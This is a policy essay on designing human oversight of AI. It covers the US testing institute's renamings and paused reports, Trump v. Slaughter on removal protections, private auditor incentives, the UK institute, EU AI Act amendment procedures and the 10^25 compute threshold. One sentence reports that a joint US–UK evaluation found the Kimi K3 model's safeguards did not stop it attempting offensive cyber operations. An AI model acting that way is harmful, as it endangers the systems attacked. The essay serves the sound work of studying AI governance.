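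Lawful use of the agency's records may be the hardest danger to spot. Logs that show which reviewers catch errors also show which of them most often reverse refusals, and a manager could use the logs to reassign those reviewers. Records of past decisions show which justifications have been accepted. Destroying the logs would protect the reviewers but would also hide abuse, so the designer has to decide who can read them. Auditors and courts may need every entry, while managers may need only totals for each team. The designer can test this by asking whether a new government could lawfully give its own staff the full logs, and whether anyone outside the agency would find out.

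## Choosing where reviewers sit and who can remove them

If a new government gave its own staff access to an agency's full logs, the people who keep those logs would know first, but whether they could object would depend on who employs them. A designer can place reviewers in a ministry, in an agency whose leaders the government cannot freely dismiss, in private firms that a public body accredits, or in a team at the company that builds the AI.

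| | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | Access and expertise | How they can fail when politics shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Taxpayers, through the ministry's budget | The minister | Whatever developers agree to or the law requires; government salaries make hiring harder | A new government replaces the head or stops publication |
| Protected agency | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | The government, but only for reasons such as misconduct | Often a legal power to demand documents; staff can build long careers | The government leaves seats empty, or a court strikes down the protection |
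| Accredited private auditors | Usually the company they audit | The company, or the accrediting body | Whatever the contract allows; firms can pay market salaries | The government relaxes accreditation, or companies drop audits that no law requires |
| Team inside the developer | The developer | The developer's executives | The fullest access to unreleased models | Executives cut checks that the government no longer expects |

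Reviewers closer to the developer usually have more access. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that the big AI companies can limit the access of outside evaluators or stop using them.

Reviewers inside a company are still exposed to politics, because a government can put pressure on their employer. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Financial Express reports that the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic that June. Neither article reports that Anthropic weakened its internal checks as a result, but executives who stand to lose government business have a reason to consider what the government wants.

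### The US testing institute from 2023 to 2026

The United States put its main reviewer of AI models in a ministry, the Commerce Department. The department founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Developers shared their models by voluntary agreement, and the institute could not block a release.

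In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role appeared to be more or less the same. It would still evaluate models, develop voluntary standards with industry, and make voluntary agreements with companies.

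The institute's work then grew. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study whether Chinese models censored answers or followed Communist Party talking points. In April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST also lists an agreement for it to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI that federal bodies may buy. The institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden years, and in May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' second-hand account of a Reuters report, details of these agreements had disappeared from the department's website by mid-May. In July, Financial Express still listed all five companies as working with the institute.

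The leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term. The department says it changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). But in a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, writes that the administration ousted Burns after four days in the job, and that many people blame its hostility towards Anthropic. If they are right, the institute lost a director with rare expertise because of a quarrel with one developer. Most people who know how to test the strongest models have worked for the companies that build them, so the same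 thing could easily happen again.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Companies could then voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. A week later, Gizmodo summarised a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, though it was expected to continue its evaluations internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

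Fall resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason, but an official told Axios that he was never meant to stay long (Quartz, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the institute.

By October it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence". On 12 October, CNA carried a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the institute six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, AP cited two former government officials as saying that institute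 officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute still had no permanent director.

### What changed and what continued

The new names were a poor guide to the institute's work:

| | What changed | What continued or grew |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" disappeared in 2025 and "AI" in 2026 | The institute stayed within NIST |
| Mandate | More emphasis on innovation and Chinese models; other agencies took charge of classified cyber benchmarks | It remained industry's main contact for voluntary testing |
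| Staff | Burns and Fall left within months; senior staff were drawn closer to the White House | NIST's director took over as acting head |
| Testing | No published evidence of a general halt | Agreements expanded to five large developers |
| Publication | Officials paused public reports on models in June 2026 | A joint assessment of one Chinese model appeared in July, and general guidance appeared later |

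The institute's name has been a poor guide to changes in its work. The work barely changed when the institute was renamed in June 2025, and the name stayed the same in June 2026, when the public lost most of its view of the results. Some work is still published, although AP writes that the institute has stopped publishing its research. In July 2026 it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute, and the result is on NIST's website. NIST has also announced guidance, under the institute's newest name, on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. Khanna makes a narrower complaint than AP, writing that the institute no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though it was supposed to study them under the administration's own plan.

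Some people told AP that moving staff towards the White House could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, as its budget is only $10 million a year. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. The pause in reports supports the fear of muting. AP gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have little chance of discovering one if reports stay secret.

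Secrecy also has a real justification, because a detailed report on how a model finds software vulnerabilities could help attackers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts this in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), addressed to Kratsios and Cairncross. He praises the NSA's expertise but asks the administration to let the institute publish its research as far as possible, because other researchers build on it. He also notes that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The government could keep dangerous details classified and still publish which models it tested, for which risks, and whether they passed.

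Every one of these changes came through an appointment, an announcement or an instruction. Congress did not have to vote on any of them.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Slaughter*

One traditional remedy is an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss only for serious misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court removed that protection for most regulators, three weeks after officials paused the institute's reports.

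The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited none of the legal grounds for removal. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

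On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, that officials who carry out the laws use that power and so must answer to the president, and that this requires the president to be able to dismiss them at will. He found support in the first Congress's debates of 1789 and in *Myers*, a 1926 case about a postmaster. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection on the theory that its work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

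Roberts did not fully define executive power, but he wrote that an agency uses it when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. The FTC does so in at least three ways: it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues them in federal court.

Under the opinion, the rule need not cover an agency that uses no executive power, and Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. The Court did not decide whether the rule covers specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also left the question open for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's distinct history.

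On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about Trump's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld the governors' protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says the Court based it on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. Under either reading, an AI regulator could not easily claim the same exception, because it has no history like the central bank's.

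Roberts also argued that presidential control is democratic because voters know whom to blame when one person is responsible. An agency shielded from the president, he said, often becomes more obedient to Congress instead. This is the best argument for putting AI reviewers in a ministry. But voters can't blame a president for ignoring a dangerous test result they never learn about, so the argument is much weaker when the results are secret.

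Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. She also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but doubted whether Congress would have given these agencies such large powers to make rules and decide disputes had it known that the president would effectively control them all.

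### What remains possible for a US AI regulator

The ruling changed nothing for the testing institute, whose directors never had this protection. It matters for a stronger body that Congress might create. If a US AI regulator could write binding safety rules, fine developers or sue them, Congress almost certainly could not protect its leaders from dismissal. Anyone designing such a regulator therefore has to choose between giving it strong enforcement powers and protecting its leaders.

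A body that only tests models and reports to Congress has a better chance of keeping its protection from removal. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with investigative and informative powers that serve Congress's own work. But a court might well decide that the body was enforcing the law against private parties if it could force developers to hand over models, or if a failed test automatically blocked a release. The Court did not settle whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. A chief scientist within the Commerce Department might be such an official.

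Congress can still write rules about how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate consent to appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. It warns that such rules may slow an agency or stop it from acting at all.

The wording of a voting rule matters now that a president can dismiss opponents. On a five-member AI commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes means that at least one opponent must agree to any decision. If the president dismisses both opponents, as Trump did at the FTC, and appoints nobody in their place, the commission can decide nothing under that rule. But if the rule instead requires two-thirds of the members in office, the remaining three can make decisions by themselves.

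The deadlock protects people only if developers need the commission's approval to release a dangerous model. A president who wants releases then has to restore a working commission. If developers may instead release models unless the commission objects, the president can remove the safeguard by dismissing two people.

### Congress after the 2026 election

The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027. A new majority in either chamber would change who leads its committees and can demand documents, but not who can dismiss the testing institute's director. To give the institute a protected right to publish, Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Gorsuch expects presidents to veto laws that reduce their power over agencies.

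Congress can act more easily through the budget, though a larger budget would not guarantee publication. Letters have achieved little so far. Members of both parties have objected to the loss of published results, Budd in a June letter and Khanna in an August one, yet AP still reported the halt in November. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to respond by 1 September to press reports that the White House had ousted both directors, that the institute had removed documents about its testing agreements, and that officials had blocked its model assessments. But his letter also says that Fall resigned.

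A bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act would give private verifiers a role in federal law, but it has no legal force yet. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will expire and supporters would have to introduce it again in 2027.

### Separating measurement from political decisions

Andrew Freedman thinks the end of protected agencies is an opportunity. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, an opinion article written the week of the ruling, he argues that protected commissioners were never very independent, since they always had something to gain by pleasing a president and something to lose by defying one. He would protect the facts instead of trying to protect political decisions from politics.

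Freedman divides oversight between scientists, who measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is, and elected governments and the officials who answer to them, who decide how much danger to accept and when to impose a fine or halt a release. The US testing institute would set measurement standards, run its own evaluations and publish its findings. Accredited private firms called independent verification organisations would compete to test models against thresholds set by Congress or in regulations, and a firm that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Because Congress, the states and the public could all use the same findings, no single office could suppress them.

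Freedman is the chief executive and a co-founder of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such policies, so he has an interest in presenting the argument as nearly settled. But he concedes that governments could write bad standards, that firms could abuse competition, and that accreditation could become a rubber stamp.

His design depends heavily on the testing institute, which officials had told to pause its public reports about three weeks before he wrote. A White House that can silence the institute may also be able to influence which firms it accredits. The proposal would be safer if several bodies could accredit verifiers, for instance a group of states, and if verifiers had to publish their main findings directly.

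Measurement also involves political choices. The administration decided that the institute should test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and the institute later stopped publishing those results. These choices affected what the public learned, even if every measurement was accurate. Freedman could reply that Congress should choose what to test, which would at least make the choice public.

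Still, keeping testing separate from the decision to allow a model has a practical advantage. If a minister ignores a published test result, everyone can see the disagreement, whereas an office that does both jobs can avoid the disagreement by not running the test.

### When companies pay their auditors

Freedman compares private verifiers to financial auditors, who are usually paid by the companies they examine. Such an auditor may fear losing a client more than missing a danger.

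A simple model shows when accreditation can overcome this fear. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and one client's model deserves to fail. An honest report costs the auditor that client, which leaves *n* − 1. If the auditor passes the model, it keeps all *n* clients unless the accrediting body discovers the false result, which happens with probability *q* and puts the auditor out of business. Honesty pays when *n* − 1 is greater than (1 − *q*)*n*, which simplifies to

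*q* > 1 / *n*

The threat of losing accreditation gives an auditor with 100 clients reason to be honest if the accrediting body catches more than 1% of false passes. With five clients, the body must catch more than 20%, and with one client the threat is never enough. The testing institute works with only five large developers, so an auditor that specialises in the most advanced models will probably have few clients. Some auditors would be honest anyway because they care about safety or their reputation, but a designer should not count on that.

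Competition among auditors can weaken oversight if developers choose their own, because a developer that fears an honest report can hire someone else. A government could avoid this by collecting a fee from all developers and assigning auditors itself. An honest auditor would then lose no business by failing a model. But the government would gain power over the auditors, and a later government could send the strictest ones to companies it disliked. Random assignment from a public list would reduce that risk.

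Someone must also repeat a sample of the audits, or *q* will be close to zero. Repeating them takes skilled staff and access to the models, which raises again the problem of who funds and instructs the public institute.

A developer can also have power over an auditor it doesn't pay, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's unpaid assessment show. An audit law should therefore specify what the auditor may see and publish, as well as who pays.

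### Which audit arrangements are binding

Freedman reports that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills to establish private verification. California has chosen a registry of auditors, while Illinois has chosen to require audits. A registry sets conditions for auditors who want to join and helps companies and public bodies find qualified ones, but it does not by itself make developers hire them. An audit duty binds the developer, so a company cannot drop the audit just because political conditions change. But if the developer can choose its auditor, the duty creates the conflict of interest in the model above. A state that combined a duty with a well-run registry could restrict developers to qualified auditors.

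In the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies made promises directly to the president. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, and AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

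Even a company that kept its promise could leave much unexamined. A model can do exactly what its designers intended and still help a criminal build a weapon. An auditor who checks only whether the model follows its designers' intentions would not report that as a failure.

Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told AP that such arrangements leave the mission of government evaluators unclear. One sensible answer is for public evaluators to check the private ones, the work that determines *q*. The administration has instead given coordination of federal AI work to a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, whose commissioners the president can now dismiss at will.

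### The UK institute

The UK also keeps its main testing body in a ministry. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no dedicated law behind it, and relies on developers to share models voluntarily. AP puts the budget of its American counterpart at about one-eighth of the institute's. The larger budget helps the institute pay for expertise but gives it no right of access to models. Anthropic reportedly released one of its 2026 models without submitting it to the institute first, which UK law allows.

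There has been a call in Parliament to put the institute on a statutory footing. A statute could require developers to submit their most capable models before release, give the institute a right to publish, and limit a minister's power to dismiss its head. *Slaughter* applies only in the United States, so Parliament can give the institute enforcement powers and still protect its head. A later majority could repeal the statute, but it would have to do so openly. Without a statute, ministers can change the institute by private instruction.

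Developers may share more with an institute they trust than the law could force from them, including early models and their own researchers' time. If access were compulsory, they might hand over only the minimum. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a basic level of access and leaving room for voluntary cooperation beyond it.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that working with a foreign institute can also help protect oversight. The American and British institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and the result became public while the American institute's reports were officially on hold. The partnership may have made publication easier, though nobody has explained the exception. If each institute had a 30% chance of being silenced in a given year, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of both being silenced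 that year would be 9%.

With most leading models, however, the causes are related because both institutes need the same developer's permission to test them. A second institute adds much less protection when one company can refuse them both. Kimi K3 is an exception because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test.

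## Deciding which rules to fix and who may change the rest

A statute that gives reviewers access to AI models, or protects their head from dismissal, can set detailed rules or leave most decisions for later. For example, it might require a person to check every refusal of benefits, or require only that the agency ensure adequate human review. If the reviewers' skill changes, someone has to amend the detailed rule. The general rule can stay the same, but whoever applies it decides what counts as adequate.

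### Precise rules and broad standards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a precise rule do this before people act, while those who write a broad standard leave it to the official or court that later judges the case. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to study the problem in detail, but standards cost more to apply because people have to guess what they mean or pay for advice, and an official has to think through every case. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper for decisions that come up often.

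If a rule takes *F* more hours to write than a standard and saves *s* hours each time someone applies it, it saves time overall once officials have applied it more than *F*/*s* times. Suppose a precise rule about which benefit claims need review takes 360 more hours to write than a standard and saves nine minutes per claim. The invented agency would recover those 360 hours after 2,400 claims, which it receives in about nine days.

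The calculation is different for an institute that tests five AI models a year. If a precise testing rule also takes 360 extra hours to write and saves 60 hours per model, it makes up the extra hours after six models. The rule is therefore worth writing if it stays useful for two years, but not if it goes out of date after one.

These sums don't account for mistakes. A precise rule will cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A skilled and well-meaning official can avoid both errors by applying a standard, while a weak reviewer may do better with a rule. A hostile government can also exploit a standard, as it can other loose procedures, by appointing officials who think two minutes per claim is adequate review.

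### What ChatGPT did to the AI Act's draft

Drafters often hope broad wording will spare them later amendments, and sometimes it does. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) gives the example of Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915, whose general terms still govern agreements made with technology that did not exist when the Act was written.

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act defined AI broadly and sorted systems by purpose. A system for choosing job applicants would be high-risk, for example, while most systems for entertainment would face few duties. This approach did not suit the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The model could help assess job applicants, write stories or produce software, so it had no single purpose that determined its class. Lawmakers added a separate chapter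 for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) argues that nobody can write AI rules that will last unchanged, because lawmakers cannot predict what new abilities will emerge, and loose definitions don't help when the categories themselves stop making sense.

The episode supports the narrower conclusion that the draft Act lacked duties for the developer of a general-purpose model. The classes based on purpose are still in the Act, and they still work for a company that turns such a model into a hiring tool. The gap was partly foreseeable, since government negotiators had begun drafting provisions on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared. But regulators could not have filled it through better interpretation, because they can stretch the meaning of "high-risk" much more easily than they can invent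 new duties for a different company.

Lawmakers were lucky that ChatGPT appeared before they had adopted the Act, because they could add the chapter during negotiations already under way. After adoption, they would have needed an amending law, which is slower but possible. They amended the Act in July 2026, less than a year after the Commission had announced the revision.

### Schrepel's study of eight EU laws

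Schrepel examined whether recent EU laws include ways to correct such gaps. He chose eight digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024: the Data Governance Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the Chips Act, the Data Act, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. He assessed each against fourteen criteria in four groups.

| Group | Criteria | Main findings |
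|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data on the law's effects; real-time data; data that software can process | About three-quarters of the laws require some data collection, but only one requires real-time monitoring and two require machine-readable reports |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; review dates; whether reviews are compulsory | Review dates are common, usually every three to five years, but only two laws define indicators |
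| Means of change | The legal procedure; the areas open to faster measures; the parts open to change; whether rules can become stricter, looser or both | Six laws allow revision of any part, but only through full legislation |
| Learning | A body charged with proposing changes; who may start a revision; consultation; impact assessments | Bodies with such a mandate are rare, and in all eight laws only the Commission can formally start a revision |

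The AI Act does comparatively well. It has an AI Office within the Commission, a Board of national representatives that can recommend amendments, and an Advisory Forum that contributes expertise. The AI Office must also develop a method for assessing risk, which gives later reviews a more definite basis than a general impression. The Chips Act is the other law with defined indicators, such as the participation of small firms and the amount of venture capital. The Digital Services Act does best on data, since it lets regulators monitor very large platforms through a direct software connection.

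Schrepel still criticises the AI Act because national authorities cannot force a revision, companies need not report in machine-readable form, and the Commission decides whether to act on what it learns. Two of his criticisms are overstated. He writes that Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list but not remove them, although Article 7(3) allows removals under stricter conditions. He also writes that the Commission "may" propose revisions when technology changes. Article 112 (*Evaluation and Review*) obliges it to do so "if necessary", though this makes little practical difference because the Commission judges what is necessary.

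A larger limitation is that the study codes what the laws permit or require, not whether anyone used those powers. A law could meet most of the criteria and never change. Ordinary legislation, which produced the AI Act's first major amendment, can change any EU law whatever its score, so even a law with no review date could change often. Schrepel also did not compare results, such as injuries or wrongful refusals, under laws with high and low scores, so a drafter can use his study to identify missing tools but not to estimate how much good they would do.

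### Adaptation and legal certainty

The main objection to adaptable law, which Schrepel takes seriously, is that people cannot plan if officials may change the rules at any time. Officials could also use that freedom to enforce them arbitrarily. His answer is to make the process of change predictable. If a law names the indicators that start a review and the procedure that follows, companies know when their duties might change.

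This is only part of an answer, because a company may know the date of a review but not its outcome. Larsson and colleagues describe a practical difficulty that arises if the Commission adds a finished system to the high-risk list. Developers of high-risk systems must follow rules about how they collect and label data, and the developer of a finished system may have no way to reconstruct those steps, even with a year or two to prepare. Lawmakers could exempt systems already in use, but then the oldest systems would escape the new rule.

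Schrepel proposes four principles for designing adaptable laws. Legislators should keep fundamental rights and liability in the main law and put technical details, such as limits on computation, in measures that officials can change faster. Regulators should receive continuous data. Several bodies, including national authorities, should be able to start a review when an indicator reaches a set level. Expert bodies should keep a record of what they learn and share it across related laws, so that a change in one does not create a conflict with another.

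The third principle would help if the Commission ignored a problem, but it would also give more people a chance to weaken the rules. One version would let member states with at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review. France and Germany have about 34% between them, so with one ally the size of Denmark they could demand a review of any rule that burdened their own AI companies. A review doesn't have to end in a change, so the risk is tolerable as long as somebody other than those states decides the outcome.

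### Who can change which part of the AI Act

The AI Act already has the kind of layers Schrepel recommends. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, shows what belongs to each layer.

| Procedure | What it can change | Who acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full legislation | Anything, including the definition of AI, the banned practices and the broad areas of high-risk use | The Commission proposes | The European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments |
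| Delegated act | Particular uses within the high-risk areas, conditions for exemption, technical documents, the threshold for the most capable models | The Commission | Parliament or the Council, by objecting in time |
| Implementing act | Detailed arrangements, such as those for testing AI under a regulator's supervision | The Commission | A committee of member-state representatives |
| Guidelines | The Commission's explanation of what the law means | The Commission | Nobody has a veto, but courts can disagree |
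| Harmonised standards | Technical methods that count as compliance | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Companies may show compliance in another way |

A delegated act by the Commission takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The EU AI Act's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* gives them three months to do so, and either can extend this by three more. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720. If 600 members vote and 350 of them object, Parliament's objection fails, and the act takes effect unless the Council objects. Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, but this does not cancel acts already in force.

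Delegated acts could not previously change the duty of human oversight in Article 14. Since July 2026, the Commission has been able to limit the duty for AI in certain regulated products, if other EU law gives equal or better protection. The Commission cannot rewrite Article 14 for benefits systems, but it could remove them from the high-risk list if they no longer posed a significant risk, which would end the duty for them without changing its text.

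Larsson and colleagues question whether this division is lawful. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only "non-essential" parts of a law, and the list of high-risk uses largely determines which systems face the Act's strictest duties. They think a court is unlikely to strike the power down, but they worry that unelected officials can decide so much of the law's scope.

The concern is greater for harmonised standards, which private bodies write, mostly with experts from industry. Consumer groups, trade unions and small firms have trouble keeping track of what these bodies decide. A company that meets a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so most companies will probably use one. Because the planned standards cover human oversight, a committee that few voters have heard of may decide in practice how much a reviewer must be able to see and do.

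### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The training threshold in Article 51 is an example of how these layers work. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

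Negotiators chose computation because it was a rough guide to ability and developers could measure it, while there was no agreed test for dangerous abilities. The threshold they agreed on in December 2023 covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was just below the amount used for the leading models of the day.

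The threshold for "systemic" AI models soon looked out of date. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months. The July 2026 text still sets it at 10²⁵.

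Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it should identify the most advanced models, it has to rise as developers train larger ones. If it should identify models that can do a certain kind of harm, it may have to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the threshold, and it would be no less dangerous unless defences had improved. The Act compares a model's abilities with those of the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold.

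The Act allows exceptions to its threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it after judging the model's abilities and reach. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers combined a rule that is easy to apply with a standard for correcting its mistakes. Applying the standard takes skilled staff, however, and the 2026 note gave low priority to updating the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold without investing in those judgments, it will miss more of the smaller models that have become dangerous.

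Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline for deciding. A Commission that wanted weaker oversight could raise the threshold to 10²⁷, and Parliament or the Council would have three to six months to object. A court could later annul the change if the state of the art did not justify it.

The Commission can set a related threshold with even less scrutiny, because Parliament and the Council have no veto over its guidelines. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that these guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. That threshold determines which developers have any duties under the chapter.

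Lawmakers could avoid repeated disputes by writing a formula instead of a number. For example, the extra duties might apply to any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest known model. The threshold would rise as the largest model grew, without an amendment. But one company could exempt many of its rivals by training a single enormous model, so the formula would need to cap the threshold.

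### Rules that can only become stricter

People who fear that later officials will weaken a rule sometimes propose a ratchet, which lets officials tighten the rule but not loosen it. The AI Act has a milder form, which allows particular rules to loosen only if the overall level of protection does not fall. This requirement applies when the Commission removes a use from the high-risk list or adds a condition for exemption, but not when it changes the 10²⁵ threshold. Legislators can still lower protection, because a later law can repeal the requirement.

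A ratchet on the method of oversight is dangerous when reviewers lose their skill. If the law let the benefits agency raise the share of claims that people check but never lower it, the agency would have to keep its weaker reviewers checking every claim, even though they add more errors than they remove. It would be better to put the ratchet on the result, by forbidding any change that increases wrongful refusals and letting the agency choose the method.

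A ratchet also preserves mistakes that make a rule too strict. Suppose the right share of claims to review is always 20%, but each official study estimates it at 10%, 20% or 30% with equal probability. If the agency can only raise the share, there is an 87% chance that it will be stuck at 30% after five studies. If the agency could also lower the share, it might correct the error after the next study.

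A ratchet on the method gives firm but narrow protection against a hostile government. A minister who can't reduce the required share of reviews can still leave posts empty or give each reviewer less time. A ratchet on the result covers those tactics too, but only if someone outside the ministry measures the result. Otherwise, a minister could change what counts as a wrongful refusal. A ratchet can also lock in rules that are strict on the wrong people. For example, a government that wants to cut spending might require three officials to approve every payment, and a ratchet would then stop its successor from removing that requirement.

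### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule makes change harder in both directions. Suppose a nine-member board decides what share of claims people should review. One member wants 10%, another 20%, and so on up to 90%, and the current share is 50%. Tests then show that the reviewers have become worse, so every member wants 20 percentage points less review than before, with a minimum of zero. A simple majority would now reduce the share to 30%. If a change needs seven votes, the share stays at 50%, because only six members want less.

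Now suppose that the reviewers are as good as ever, but a new government replaces the members who wanted 80% and 90% with two who want no review. The nine preferences are the same as in the first case, so a simple majority would again cut the share to 30%, and the seven-vote rule would again keep it at 50%. The voting rule gives the same result whether the preferences changed because of new evidence or new appointments. If the government also replaced the member who wanted 70%, the seven-vote rule would no longer protect the 50% share, since seven members would then want less.

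One way to separate the two cases is to make the required number of votes depend on evidence. The board might normally need seven votes to reduce review, but only five if an outside auditor planted errors and found that reviewers caught less than a set share of them. A hostile government would then have to control the auditor as well as the board.

A supermajority rule that protects good oversight from a bad government will also protect that government's changes if it ever controls enough seats to make them. If changes need seven votes, a government that fills seven seats for one term can abolish review, and its successor will need seven votes to restore it. Supermajority rules are therefore safest when members serve staggered terms, so that no single government fills most of the seats.

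### Separating the power to propose from the power to approve

Lawmakers can also let one body propose changes and another accept or reject them. Suppose the current share of reviews is 50%, the ministry wants 10%, and an independent panel wants 40%. The panel would accept any share between 30% and 50%, because none is further from 40% than the current rule. The ministry can therefore get 30% by making a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which is well below what the panel wants but well above the 10% the ministry would have chosen alone. If the panel could amend the proposal, it could set the share at 40%.

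This arrangement works badly if the proposer doesn't want a necessary change. If the reviewers had lost their skill and the panel wanted to reduce review to 20%, a ministry that employed the reviewers and wanted to protect their jobs could block the change by proposing nothing. The EU has the same weakness, because the Commission has nearly all the power to propose changes to the AI Act. Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a new threshold but cannot adopt one themselves by delegated act.

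A designer can reduce the risk of inaction by letting a second body make proposals, or by requiring the original proposer to publish its reasons when it leaves a rule unchanged after a warning. A hostile government must capture both the proposer and the approver to weaken a rule, but only one of them to block an improvement. Separating proposal from approval therefore works better for rules that are already good than for rules that need frequent repair.

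### Claude's constitution

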